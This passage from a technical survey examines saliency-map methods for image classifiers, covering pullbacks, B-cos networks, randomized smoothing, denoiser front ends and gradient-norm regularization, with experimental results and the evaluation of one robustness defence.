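Satkiewicz takes five steps of length α = 20, and the explanation is the difference between the last image and the first. If the chosen class isn't in the photograph, this difference shows what to add or change. In his examples, the steps produced sharp structures specific to classes such as "mosque" and "mud turtle", while following the ordinary gradient mostly produced noise.

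The first section attributed most of the noise to slopes that training leaves unconstrained. Soft gates, like SmoothGrad, can't remove such slopes when they are the same at every image. If softening the gates of an ordinary ResNet-50 is enough to reveal a mosque, the weights already contain a readable pattern for the class, and hard gates obscure it more than the first section's explanation allows.

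The pictures are weaker evidence than those from adversarially trained networks, though. Satkiewicz judged them by eye and started from photographs, whereas Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry random images. A photograph already contains many of the edges and textures that make a result look natural.

### The experiments

Satkiewicz tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG11, and a Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), all with their published weights, and used each method to explain 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows average results for ResNet-50. GradientAscent is PullbackAscent with the ordinary gradient. The times are for ten images on a laptop graphics processor.

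| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus | Faithfulness Correlation | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) | Random Logit (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 2.63 |
| GradientAscent | 29.5 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
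| PullbackAscent | 5.4 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Infidelity replaces square patches of the image with random values and checks whether the map φ predicts the change in the logit:

Infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where I is the change to the image. The test first rescales each map to fit as well as possible, so only its pattern counts. Focus measures how much of the map falls on the target class in a mosaic of several images. Faithfulness Correlation resembles muFidelity but replaces patches with grey. Max Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map after a small change to the image.

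Satkiewicz also replaced gradients with pullbacks in SmoothGrad and FusionGrad. That makes four pairs of methods, which he compared on three networks and five measures, leaving out Random Logit. Pullbacks were better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. He judged each comparison by the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference per image, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

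The gains varied by measure. Pullbacks improved Infidelity and Focus in all 24 of their comparisons and Max Sensitivity in 11 of 12. On the two measures that correlate a map's values with changes in the output, pullbacks did better in 11 comparisons and worse in 6, and the other 7 were inconclusive.

Satkiewicz tested different changes on the convolutional networks and the transformer. For ResNet-50 and VGG11, the whole effect comes from softening, and 33 of 40 comparisons improved. PVT's activation function already has smooth gates, which stayed at their normal temperature, so the effect for PVT comes from omitting the term for changes in W(x). Only 13 of 20 PVT comparisons improved, and Max Sensitivity rose slightly for a single pullback, from 1.03 to 1.07.

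On ResNet-50, making the ReLU gates harder, with a temperature of τ = 0.3, raised Infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5. Making max-pooling almost hard left Infidelity about the same but raised Max Sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.33. The soft ReLU gates therefore account for most of the improvement in Infidelity, while soft pooling contributes to stability.

The fall in Infidelity is impressive, but a map could score well by resembling the image. Replacing patches usually lowers the logit of the true class, and a copy of the image would usually have a positive dot product with the pixel change, so it would correctly predict a drop. Scoring the image itself as a map would show how much this resemblance affects the score.

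Random Logit, the correlation between the maps for the true class and for another class chosen at random, raises a related concern. It was 0.21 for PullbackAscent and almost zero for GradientAscent. Satkiewicz argues that some similarity is natural because PullbackAscent reuses features that several classes share and gradually reshapes existing structures towards the chosen class. This is plausible, since a dog's eye, for example, is a useful starting point for a cat's eye.

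The low value for a single soft pullback may hide larger correlations on individual images, because it is the absolute value of the average signed correlation, and positive and negative correlations can cancel. The standard deviation across images was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the gradient, so many pairs of maps must have been fairly similar, or similar with the signs reversed. Maps with reversed signs look alike when displayed as absolute values, so an ordinary saliency map could look much the same for both classes.

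### Would the maps change if the weights were random?

Satkiewicz did not run the weight-randomization check or compare his maps with the gradients of adversarially trained networks. His other measures don't replace the weight-randomization check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that Infidelity rose significantly after randomizing the top two or three layers of a network, while Max Sensitivity hardly changed. A low Max Sensitivity therefore doesn't show that a map depends on the weights.

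Pullbacks may do better than guided backpropagation because they keep negative signals, so contributions for and against a class can still cancel. They are also linear in the output direction, so the pullback of class A's logit minus class B's is exactly the difference between the two pullbacks.

But soft gates have their own way of putting the image into the map. For small z,

Φ(z/τ) ≈ 1/2 + z/(τ√(2π)).

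In a network with one hidden layer and output weights r_i, the soft pullback is then approximately

(1/2)·Σ_i r_i·w_i + (1/(τ√(2π)))·Σ_i r_i·(w_i·x)·w_i.

The first sum is the same for every image. The second passes the image through the filters and back. If the layer is convolutional and each filter has the same output weight at every position, the result is a filtered copy of the image, even when the filters are random. Hard gates transmit only the sign of w_i·x, which gives a cruder copy. A soft pullback could therefore be more readable partly because it copies the image better.

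A convincing test would apply the weight-randomization check to both the signed maps and their absolute values, on images that contain several objects, as in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It would also need to adjust the temperature, because random weights change the size of z and could make every gate nearly hard or nearly one half. Pullbacks would not share the fault of guided backpropagation if randomizing the weights changed their maps about as much as it changes the plain gradient's.

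One could test whether PullbackAscent mainly redraws its input by starting from random noise, which contains nothing to redraw, and classifying the result with a different classifier.

### DAVE for vision transformers

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses the pullback as the first step of a method for vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches, which often leaves a grid pattern in the gradient. Like Satkiewicz, Wróbel and colleagues omit the term for changes in W(x). They then add a little noise to the image, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, compute the pullback and rotate the result back. They average the results over 50 such copies and multiply the average by the image, pixel by pixel, to get the map.

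Averaging over noise alone would preserve the patch grid, but the rotation removes it. After the pullbacks are rotated back, the grids lie at different angles and blur out, while the object's features still line up. This should work least well near the centre of rotation, where rotating the image barely moves anything.

On GridPG, which measures how well a map locates the right part of the image, DAVE scored 60.2 per cent for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, compared with 34.3 for SmoothGrad and 58.4 for the best competing method. For DeiT-III, a version with a newer training recipe, the scores were 65.8, 31.5 and 53.8. DAVE was slightly worse than the best competitor at keeping the map inside the object's bounding box on ViT-B, but better on the other three standard networks. Like SmoothGrad, it needs more compute as the number of copies grows. DAVE's last step multiplies by the image,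 so a recognizable object in the map is weak evidence about the network, as it was for integrated gradients.

### B-cos networks

One can also build the network so that its pullback is readable. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces each linear unit w·x by

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵ·x,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1, the unit is linear. With B = 2, it responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Training for high outputs on the right class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

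Take ŵ = (1, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2. The cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6·0.6 = 0.36. The pullback is (0.6, 0), while the gradient is about (0.98, −0.29) because the cosine also changes with x. B-cos networks have no biases, so multiplying the pullback by the input elementwise and summing gives exactly the output. Doing the same with the gradient also gives 0.36 in this example, so an exact sum doesn't show which explanation is correct, although supporters call the pullback explanations faithful by design.

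Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert existing networks instead. They set B to 2, delete the biases and fine-tune the network. They also give it each colour's complement as an extra input channel, so they can display the explanation in colour. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
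|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Most of the converted networks lost little or no accuracy, whereas the older adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost about 12 points. The converted ResNet-50 with newer weights lost 3.6 points. Those weights came from longer training with more data augmentation, so conversion may reduce accuracy more when the original training recipe is better than the one used for fine-tuning.

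In their ResNet-18 experiments, Arya and colleagues fine-tuned for 90 epochs, which takes about as many network passes as 22 epochs of PGD-3 training. Shorter training often sufficed. The converted ResNet-50s needed 46 epochs with the older weights and 10 with the newer ones to match the accuracy of the version trained from scratch, and the explanations already looked similar to those of B-cos networks after one epoch. The localization score of the ResNet-18's explanations rose from 21.4 to 87.6 per cent when Arya and colleagues removed the biases, but only to 47.2 per cent when they kept them.

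These results are for the pullback. The ordinary gradient of a B-cos network is much less useful. Wróbel and colleagues multiplied each by the input in a B-cos vision transformer and measured GridPG scores of 79.7 per cent for the pullback, which is the network's built-in explanation, and 55.7 per cent for the gradient. DAVE, which averages pullbacks, raised the score to 84.0 per cent, so averaging helped even in a network designed to make pullbacks readable.

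## Do training on noise and denoising front ends help?

Training on noise and adding a denoising front end both make gradients more readable, but a readable gradient is better evidence of what the network has learned when it comes from training on noise. A network trained on noisy images has to rely on features that survive the noise, and following its gradients can produce recognizable pictures of a class without any adversarial attacks during training. A denoising front end cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged. The gradient passes back through the denoiser to the pixels, and this makes almost any gradient look more like an image, whatever the classifier has learned.

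### Randomized smoothing

Researchers usually train on noise as one step of randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier provably robust to small changes. It replaces a classifier f by a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest,

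where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose class A gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. They prove that the winner stays the same under any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 84 and 16 per cent, R is about 0.5.

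To prove this, they find the classifier for which A would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). If A still has more than half the votes in this worst case, A wins for every possible f.

The guarantee is of little use if the votes are wrong. An ordinary network's votes usually are wrong, because the noisy copies look very different from its training images. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.25 classifies only 12 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. To reduce this mismatch, Cohen and colleagues add fresh noise to every training image, at the same level as in the vote. Their smoothed ResNet-50s classify 67 per cent of photographs correctly for σ = 0.25, 57 per cent for 0.5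 and 44 per cent for 1.0.

Training on noise takes two network passes per batch, like ordinary training, but prediction is slower because the network votes over many noisy copies of each input. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per photograph to vote over 100 copies. Certifying a radius took 110 seconds per photograph, because the proof requires a precise estimate of p_A, which they computed from 100,000 copies.

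The gradient of a smoothed network is an average over noisy copies of the input, as in SmoothGrad, but after training on noise the averaged function is a usable classifier. This function still doesn't exactly match the deployed system, because the system counts votes (the class predicted for each noisy copy), while the image-synthesis experiments described below mostly average logits.

### How noise changes the gradient

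For small noise, training on noisy images acts like a penalty on the size of the gradient, as Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Take a network with one output f and a squared-error loss. A second-order Taylor expansion, averaged over the noise, gives

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²·‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²·(f(x) − y)·Δf(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. The last term averages to zero once f(x) equals the average label of images like x. The middle term is the penalty, and it discourages slopes in every direction, including those in which clean images never vary.

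Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, for which the penalty has a different form. If we leave out the term with second derivatives again, the noise adds

(σ²/2)·Σ_i p_i·‖∇z_i − Σ_j p_j·∇z_j‖²

to the loss. This measures how much the logit gradients differ from one another, weighted by the class probabilities, and it can be small for a confident network with steep logits. In the toy network of the first section, at the image (0.6, 0.5), the sum is about 7.7. Multiplying both logits by 20 makes their gradients 20 times larger but lowers the sum to 4.3. Weak noise may therefore do little to flatten a very confident network. Strong noise doesn't have this weakness, because it carries copies across the decision boundary, where a confident network makes expensive mistakes.

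The noise levels in randomized smoothing are far too large for the Taylor expansion. The ideal classifier for very noisy images has a simple gradient, however. Let x̃ be a noisy image, and let D_A(x̃) be the average of all clean images of class A that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability given x̃. This is the best guess at the clean image for someone who knows that the class is A. The score of noisy images of class A is (D_A(x̃) − x̃)/σ². By Bayes' rule, the difference between the ideal logits of A and B is the difference between the two log densities plus a constant, so

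∇(z_A − z_B) = (D_A(x̃) − D_B(x̃)) / σ².

The gradient is the best guess at the clean image if the object is an A minus the best guess if it is a B, divided by the noise variance σ². Suppose the only clean images are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and σ = 0.5. The gradient is then (2, 0)/0.25 = (8, 0) at every noisy image. Its second component is zero because the second pixel doesn't help distinguish A from B.

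In BlockMNIST, an ordinary network's gradient highlighted both the digit and the irrelevant pattern, an example of feature leakage. This formula also implies that an ideal classifier trained with moderate noise would highlight only the digit. At that noise level, it is still clear which block contains the pattern, so the best guesses for 0 and for 1 contain the same pattern there, and their difference in that block is zero. The leakage would return if there were so much noise that the blocks were hard to tell apart. Real networks only approximate the ideal classifier, so this prediction needs to be tested in an experiment.

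### Images from noise-trained networks

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether noise training is enough for the image synthesis that Santurkar and colleagues had done with adversarially trained networks. They used the noise-trained ResNet-50s of Cohen and colleagues, mostly the one for σ = 0.5. Starting from an image x_0, they looked for

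x* = arg max over ‖x − x_0‖ ≤ 40 of E[z_t(x + ε)],

where z_t is the logit of the target class t. Each step averaged the logit gradient over 20 noisy copies and moved the image by 0.7 in that direction. With 300 steps, one picture took 6,000 gradient computations.

In one experiment, they started from photographs and chose target classes at random. The changed photographs took on coherent features of the target class, as with an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network only made them grainy. In another, they started from a blurry random image, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. The results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

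At a noise level of σ = 1.0, the gradient tended to show one whole object, while at σ = 0.25 it showed features of the class scattered over the picture. The formula for the ideal classifier suggests why. Weak noise leaves the large shapes in an image visible, so the best guesses for two classes differ only in details. Strong noise hides the large shapes too, so the guesses differ in the whole object. Strong noise also lowers accuracy more, and the most coherent pictures came from the least accurate of the three classifiers.

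Kaur and colleagues also compared networks trained on plain noise with networks from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which combines noise with attacks on the smoothed classifier. The attacks raise the share of ImageNet photographs classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 from 49 to 56 per cent. They saw no large difference between the two sets of networks' pictures, so adversarial training seems to add robustness here but not much readability.

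All of these results are pictures judged by eye, without any quantitative measurement. Sandoval-Segura notes that it is unclear how far the method falls short of adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 partly address this, but only for small images. They found that noise training brought gradients closer to the score, but too much of it moved them away again.

The choice of objective also makes the pictures harder to interpret. Following the average logit gave better pictures than following the smoothed network's cross-entropy loss, but a logit can contain a term common to all classes, so some of what the pictures show may have nothing to do with the classification. Using the loss would have given more reliable evidence, although the loss is harder to estimate from a few noisy copies.

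The ordinary network was not trained on noise and its gradients were not averaged over noisy copies, so it differed from the smoothed network in two ways. Kaur and colleagues did not try averaging with the ordinary network. They did vary the number of copies for the noise-trained network, and a single copy per step produced pictures only slightly less developed than those from 20 copies. This suggests that training matters more than averaging, but each of the 300 steps used fresh noise, so running many steps also averaged over noise to some extent.

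### What a denoiser does to the gradient

A denoising front end gives a trained classifier clean-looking images instead of training it on noise. If D is the denoiser and f a logit of the classifier, the combined system computes f(D(x̃)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

J(x̃)ᵀ·∇f(D(x̃)).

J is the Jacobian of the denoiser, a matrix whose entries measure how much each pixel of the denoised image changes with each pixel of the noisy one. The gradient with respect to the noisy image is the transpose of J times the classifier's gradient at the denoised image.

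For an ideal denoiser, J has a precise meaning. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns the average of all clean images that could have produced x̃. Each clean image x has the weight

w(x) = p(x)·exp(−‖x̃ − x‖²/2σ²),

and D(x̃) is the sum of w(x)·x divided by the sum of w(x). The derivative of w(x) with respect to x̃ is w(x)·(x − x̃)/σ². Differentiating the fraction with the quotient rule gives

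J(x̃) = (E[x·xᵀ] − E[x]·E[x]ᵀ)/σ² = Cov(x | x̃)/σ²,

where the averages use the weights w. This is the covariance of the clean image, given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. It is large in directions in which the clean image could still plausibly vary and nearly zero in directions in which natural images don't vary.

In the two-pixel case, suppose the clean values are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, and the noise variance is 0.25. For a pixel with variance s, the covariance formula gives a factor of s/(s + σ²), so the factors are 1/1.25 = 0.80 and 0.01/0.26 ≈ 0.038. If the classifier's gradient is (1, 3), the gradient of the denoiser and classifier together is about (0.80, 0.12). The nearly useless second pixel's share of the squared gradient length drops from 90 to 2 per cent, although the classifier hasn't changed.

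If the noise is weak and the clean images lie on a smooth surface, J is approximately the matrix P that projects onto the tangent space. An ideal denoiser therefore produces nearly perfect on-manifold alignment. A trained denoiser achieves less alignment because it is itself a network with kinks and leftover slopes.

### Denoising systems

Salman and colleagues built the first such system with a robustness guarantee. Their method, denoised smoothing, adds noise to an image, removes it with a custom-trained denoiser, and passes the result to an unmodified classifier. It repeats these steps and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. The guarantee of randomized smoothing still applies because it holds for any classifier, including one with a denoiser in front.

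They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and tried several ways of training it. One was to minimize the squared difference between the denoised and the clean image. Another was the stability objective, which minimizes the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and its decision on the clean one. The stability objective needs gradients from the classifier, so they used other classifiers as stand-ins when they treated the classifier as inaccessible, as with a commercial service. On ImageNet, they trained the denoisers for squared error first and then fine-tuned them for stability.

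Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). A diffusion model takes its input as √α·x plus noise of variance 1 − α, so they found the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplied the noisy image by √α and ran the model once. Their classifier was BEiT-Large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6 per cent accuracy on unmodified photographs.

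The table compares ImageNet results for σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy is the percentage of photographs that a system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12 | 4 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, denoiser trained on stand-ins | 56 | 31 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, denoiser trained through the classifier | 60 | 33 |
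| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | 70 | 52 |
| BEiT-Large with diffusion model | 82.8 | 71.1 |

The first four rows are from Salman and colleagues, whose figures for noise training are slightly higher than the 67 and 49 per cent that Cohen and colleagues measured. With the same ResNet-50, noise training clearly beats a custom denoiser. The diffusion model's much better result is partly due to a stronger classifier, but the denoiser matters too. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only at that noise level and another on the full range of noise levels. The same classifier correctly labelled 60.1 per cent of the first model's outputs and 72.3 per cent of the second's.

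The diffusion system needs no training if both networks already exist, but it is slow. One pass through the 552-million-parameter diffusion model and the classifier takes 1.5 seconds per photograph on an A100 GPU, so at that rate a vote over 100 copies takes two and a half minutes. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass through both networks.

Both papers evaluate robustness, accuracy and the look of the denoised images, but not the gradients. The covariance formula applies to denoisers that minimize squared error, so it may not describe the gradients of Salman and colleagues' best system. The stability-trained denoisers gave better certified accuracy but left strange artifacts in the images, so their Jacobians may be less image-like too.

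Later work has mostly focused on robustness. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses text-to-image generators as denoisers for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and adapts them with a few synthetic images instead of training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model instead of using the diffusion model as a front end. This takes little computation but gives lower clean and robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks.

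Work on counterfactual explanations makes more direct use of gradients. A counterfactual explanation is a realistic, slightly changed version of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) attacks an ordinary classifier through a diffusion model, so that the attack produces meaningful changes instead of noise. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's gradient to steer the diffusion process. To keep the changes meaningful, it also uses the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier. The method can therefore explain ordinary classifiers, but it still depends on adversarial training.

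### The classifier or the denoiser?

The main objection to denoising front ends is that the image-like structure in the gradient may come from the denoiser. Multiplying even a random vector by the covariance of natural images gives it the structure of natural images. Bordt and colleagues made the same point about random vectors from the tangent space.

The two-pixel example shows how much information this can hide. A classifier with gradient (1, 3) and another with gradient (1, −3) respond to the second pixel in opposite ways, and their gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Behind the same denoiser, the gradients become (0.80, 0.12) and (0.80, −0.12), with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Someone comparing the saliency maps would conclude that the two classifiers work almost the same way.

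A reasonable reply is that people deploy the combined system, so they should explain the combined system. The denoiser does suppress changes to the second pixel before they reach the classifier, so the gradient (0.80, 0.12) correctly predicts how the system responds to a small change. Blurring or filtering a saliency map afterwards, by contrast, changes the picture without changing any prediction.

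The reply works only if the denoiser stays in place. If someone adds it only to get a clearer map and then deploys the classifier alone, the map understates the classifier's response to the second pixel by a factor of 26. Even for the combined system, the gradient doesn't show which part is responsible for an error. Carlini and colleagues found that when diffusion models denoise very noisy images, they tend to add content that wasn't in the original. With σ = 1.0, full iterative denoising produced sharp, realistic images that sometimes showed a different object, while a single denoising step produced blurry but mostly faithful ones. If the denoiser turns one animal into another, the classifier may correctly identify its input, and a map of the whole system would attribute the decision to features of the wrong animal.

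Replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues did for other methods, would show how much of the structure in the maps comes from the denoiser. Comparing the maps for two classes would also help. The denoiser's Jacobian is the same for both, so any difference between the maps must come from the classifier.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to noise-trained networks, because each is a single network with no separate classifier whose gradient could be hidden. They can learn what natural images look like only from the classification task, so a recognizable dog in such a network's gradient is better evidence that the network has learned what dogs look like.

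### Readable gradients without robustness

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined noise with another kind of front end, which turns each CIFAR image into four copies at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. Each copy receives random noise, small shifts, and changes in contrast and colour, and the network takes all four together as a 12-channel image. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on these stacks for about a dozen epochs, without adversarial training.

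They also trained a small linear classifier on each intermediate layer and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that no layer can dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers from all of that class's values, and takes the third-highest result as the class's final logit. An attacker who completely fools one or two layers should therefore gain little.

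Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image and took 400 gradient steps to lower the ensemble's loss for a chosen CIFAR-100 class. The resulting pictures were recognizable, and the paper shows examples for every class. The same procedure with a leading adversarially trained network gave only suggestive patterns. Other networks also recognized the ensemble's pictures. Both the adversarially trained network and an ordinary ResNet-152 classified its apple as an apple, while the pictures made from those two networks were classified as intended only by the network used to make them. When they started from a photograph of a pear, the gradient steps added an edge that divided it into two apples.

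Fort and Lakshminarayanan report robust accuracies of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 for attacks of 8/255, which match or exceed those of the best adversarially trained networks. They present this as support for their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model whose adversarial attacks usually look interpretable to people will also be robust.

The system turned out not to be robust to a stronger attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a version with the published code and confirmed that it was robust to the standard attacks. They then plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, mostly caused by the random changes to the input, on which gradient-following attacks got stuck. To avoid this, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average while computing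 the attack, averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input, and used more steps and a different loss. They then tested the resulting images on the original system.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Robust accuracy, standard attacks (%) | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Robust accuracy, best adapted attacks (%) | 10.9 | 13.6 |

These figures are from 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's gradients are highly readable although it has very little robustness. They mention that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also combined interpretable gradients with modest robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues had earlier found something similar in networks adversarially trained with a very small radius.

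In the first version of the evaluation, each round of the attack started from the previous round's result and could add another 8/255, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025) reported this error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and fixed it. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort's preliminary test of a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, gave a robust accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, still less than half the original claim.

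Fort also argues that some successful attacks aren't failures of the model. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Most people agreed with the model when they had to choose from a short list of classes. If such cases are common, the standard test understates how well the model agrees with human vision. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes made by their attacks were interpretable.

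The multi-resolution ensemble is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that readable gradients require strong robustness. But much of the readability may come from the front end rather than from what the network learned, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made readable pictures with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They wrote the change to the image as a sum of changes at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224 and optimized them together, using random noise, small shifts and seven classifiers at once.

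Splitting the change by resolution has an effect similar to a denoiser's Jacobian. If U_r is the matrix that enlarges a change of resolution r to full size, one gradient step moves the image in the direction

(Σ_r U_r·U_rᵀ)·∇f(x).

With two pixels and resolutions of two and one, the matrix in brackets has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. It turns the toy network's gradient of (4, −3) into (5, −2) because it triples the part that both pixels share and leaves their difference unchanged. On a photograph, the same effect strengthens coarse shapes relative to fine noise for any classifier.

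Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CLIP to optimize an image to match a description of the University of Cambridge. Following the plain gradient produced pure noise. Adding random noise during the optimization, which amounts to SmoothGrad spread over many steps, produced only a hint of structure. When random shifts were also added, the shapes of buildings appeared, and with all the resolutions the picture became fully recognizable. This is a single example, but it tests averaging gradients over noisy inputs in a network without special noise training, which Kaur and colleagues' experiment did not. Averaging alone did little, which is a further reason to think that the noise-trained ResNet-50s have readable gradients mostly because of their training.

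## Does penalizing gradient size or curvature work?

Penalizing the size of the loss gradient works well if the network has smooth activation functions. On ImageNet, a transformer trained this way had gradients that looked much like those of an adversarially trained one. It also had slightly higher clean accuracy and took about 60 per cent of the computation to train. The same penalty failed on a ReLU network. Penalizing curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from one image to the next, makes gradients steadier. Whether it also makes them readable depends on which function's curvature training reduces.

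### From the worst attack to a penalty

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss within a radius ε of each image. For a small radius, the loss at x + δ is approximately loss(x) + δ·∇loss(x). An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε does best to move each one by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its derivative. Each pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its derivative, so

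max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε·‖∇loss(x)‖_1,

where ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any pixel and ‖·‖_1 is the sum of absolute values. Gradient-norm regularization trains the network on the right-hand side, which requires no attack.

In the toy network of the first section, the loss gradient at (0.6, 0.5) is (−1.6, 1.6), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 3.2. For a radius of 0.05, the formula predicts that the worst attack raises the loss by 0.16, from 0.51 to 0.67. The true worst loss is 0.69, because the loss curves upwards.

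If the attacker's limit is on Euclidean length, the same argument gives the gradient's Euclidean length as the penalty. Many methods use the squared length instead. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives the square by removing the fixed limit on the attack's length r and subtracting r²/(2s) from the attacker's gain. If the gradient has length g, the net gain is r·g − r²/(2s), which is largest at r = s·g, where it equals s·g²/2.

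A small gradient alone doesn't make a network robust. Let m(x) be the network's margin, which is its output for the right class minus its highest output for any other class. Finlay and Oberman prove that no attack of length ε can succeed if

(m(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇m(x)‖ ≥ ε,

where ω(ε) is the largest error that the linear approximation can make within that distance. The margin must therefore be large, its gradient small and the approximation accurate. Dividing every output by ten shrinks the margin and the gradient equally and achieves nothing. High confidence can also shrink the loss gradient without making the network robust. Anyone who tests a penalized network therefore has to include attacks that don't follow its gradient.

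### Double backpropagation and a shortcut

The penalty contains derivatives with respect to the pixels, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced a procedure for this, double backpropagation, in the early 1990s. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the input gradient. The software records both passes and computes the size of the gradient. A second backward pass then uses this record to compute how each weight affects that size.

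Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation. They compute the gradient's direction d, scaled to length 1, treat it as a constant and use

‖∇loss(x)‖² ≈ ((loss(x + h·d) − loss(x)) / h)²,

with h = 0.01. Training then needs only ordinary backpropagation at x and x + h·d. In the toy network, the estimated length of the gradient is 2.31, while the true length is 2.27. The excess comes from curvature. Finlay and Oberman consider it an advantage, because lowering the estimate also lowers ω. They found the shortcut about 10 per cent faster than double backpropagation on networks for handwritten digits and about 50 per cent faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

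With this shortcut, a penalty is nearly the same as single-step adversarial training, because both take a step along the loss gradient and discourage a high loss there. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) describes an earlier version called DataGrad, which finds an adversarial example and penalizes the difference between its loss and the original image's loss.

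The table gives Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results for ReLU networks, converted from error rates to accuracies. Robust accuracy is measured against the best of several attacks on each image, including one that uses no gradient.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, 2/255 (%) | Robust, 8/255 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
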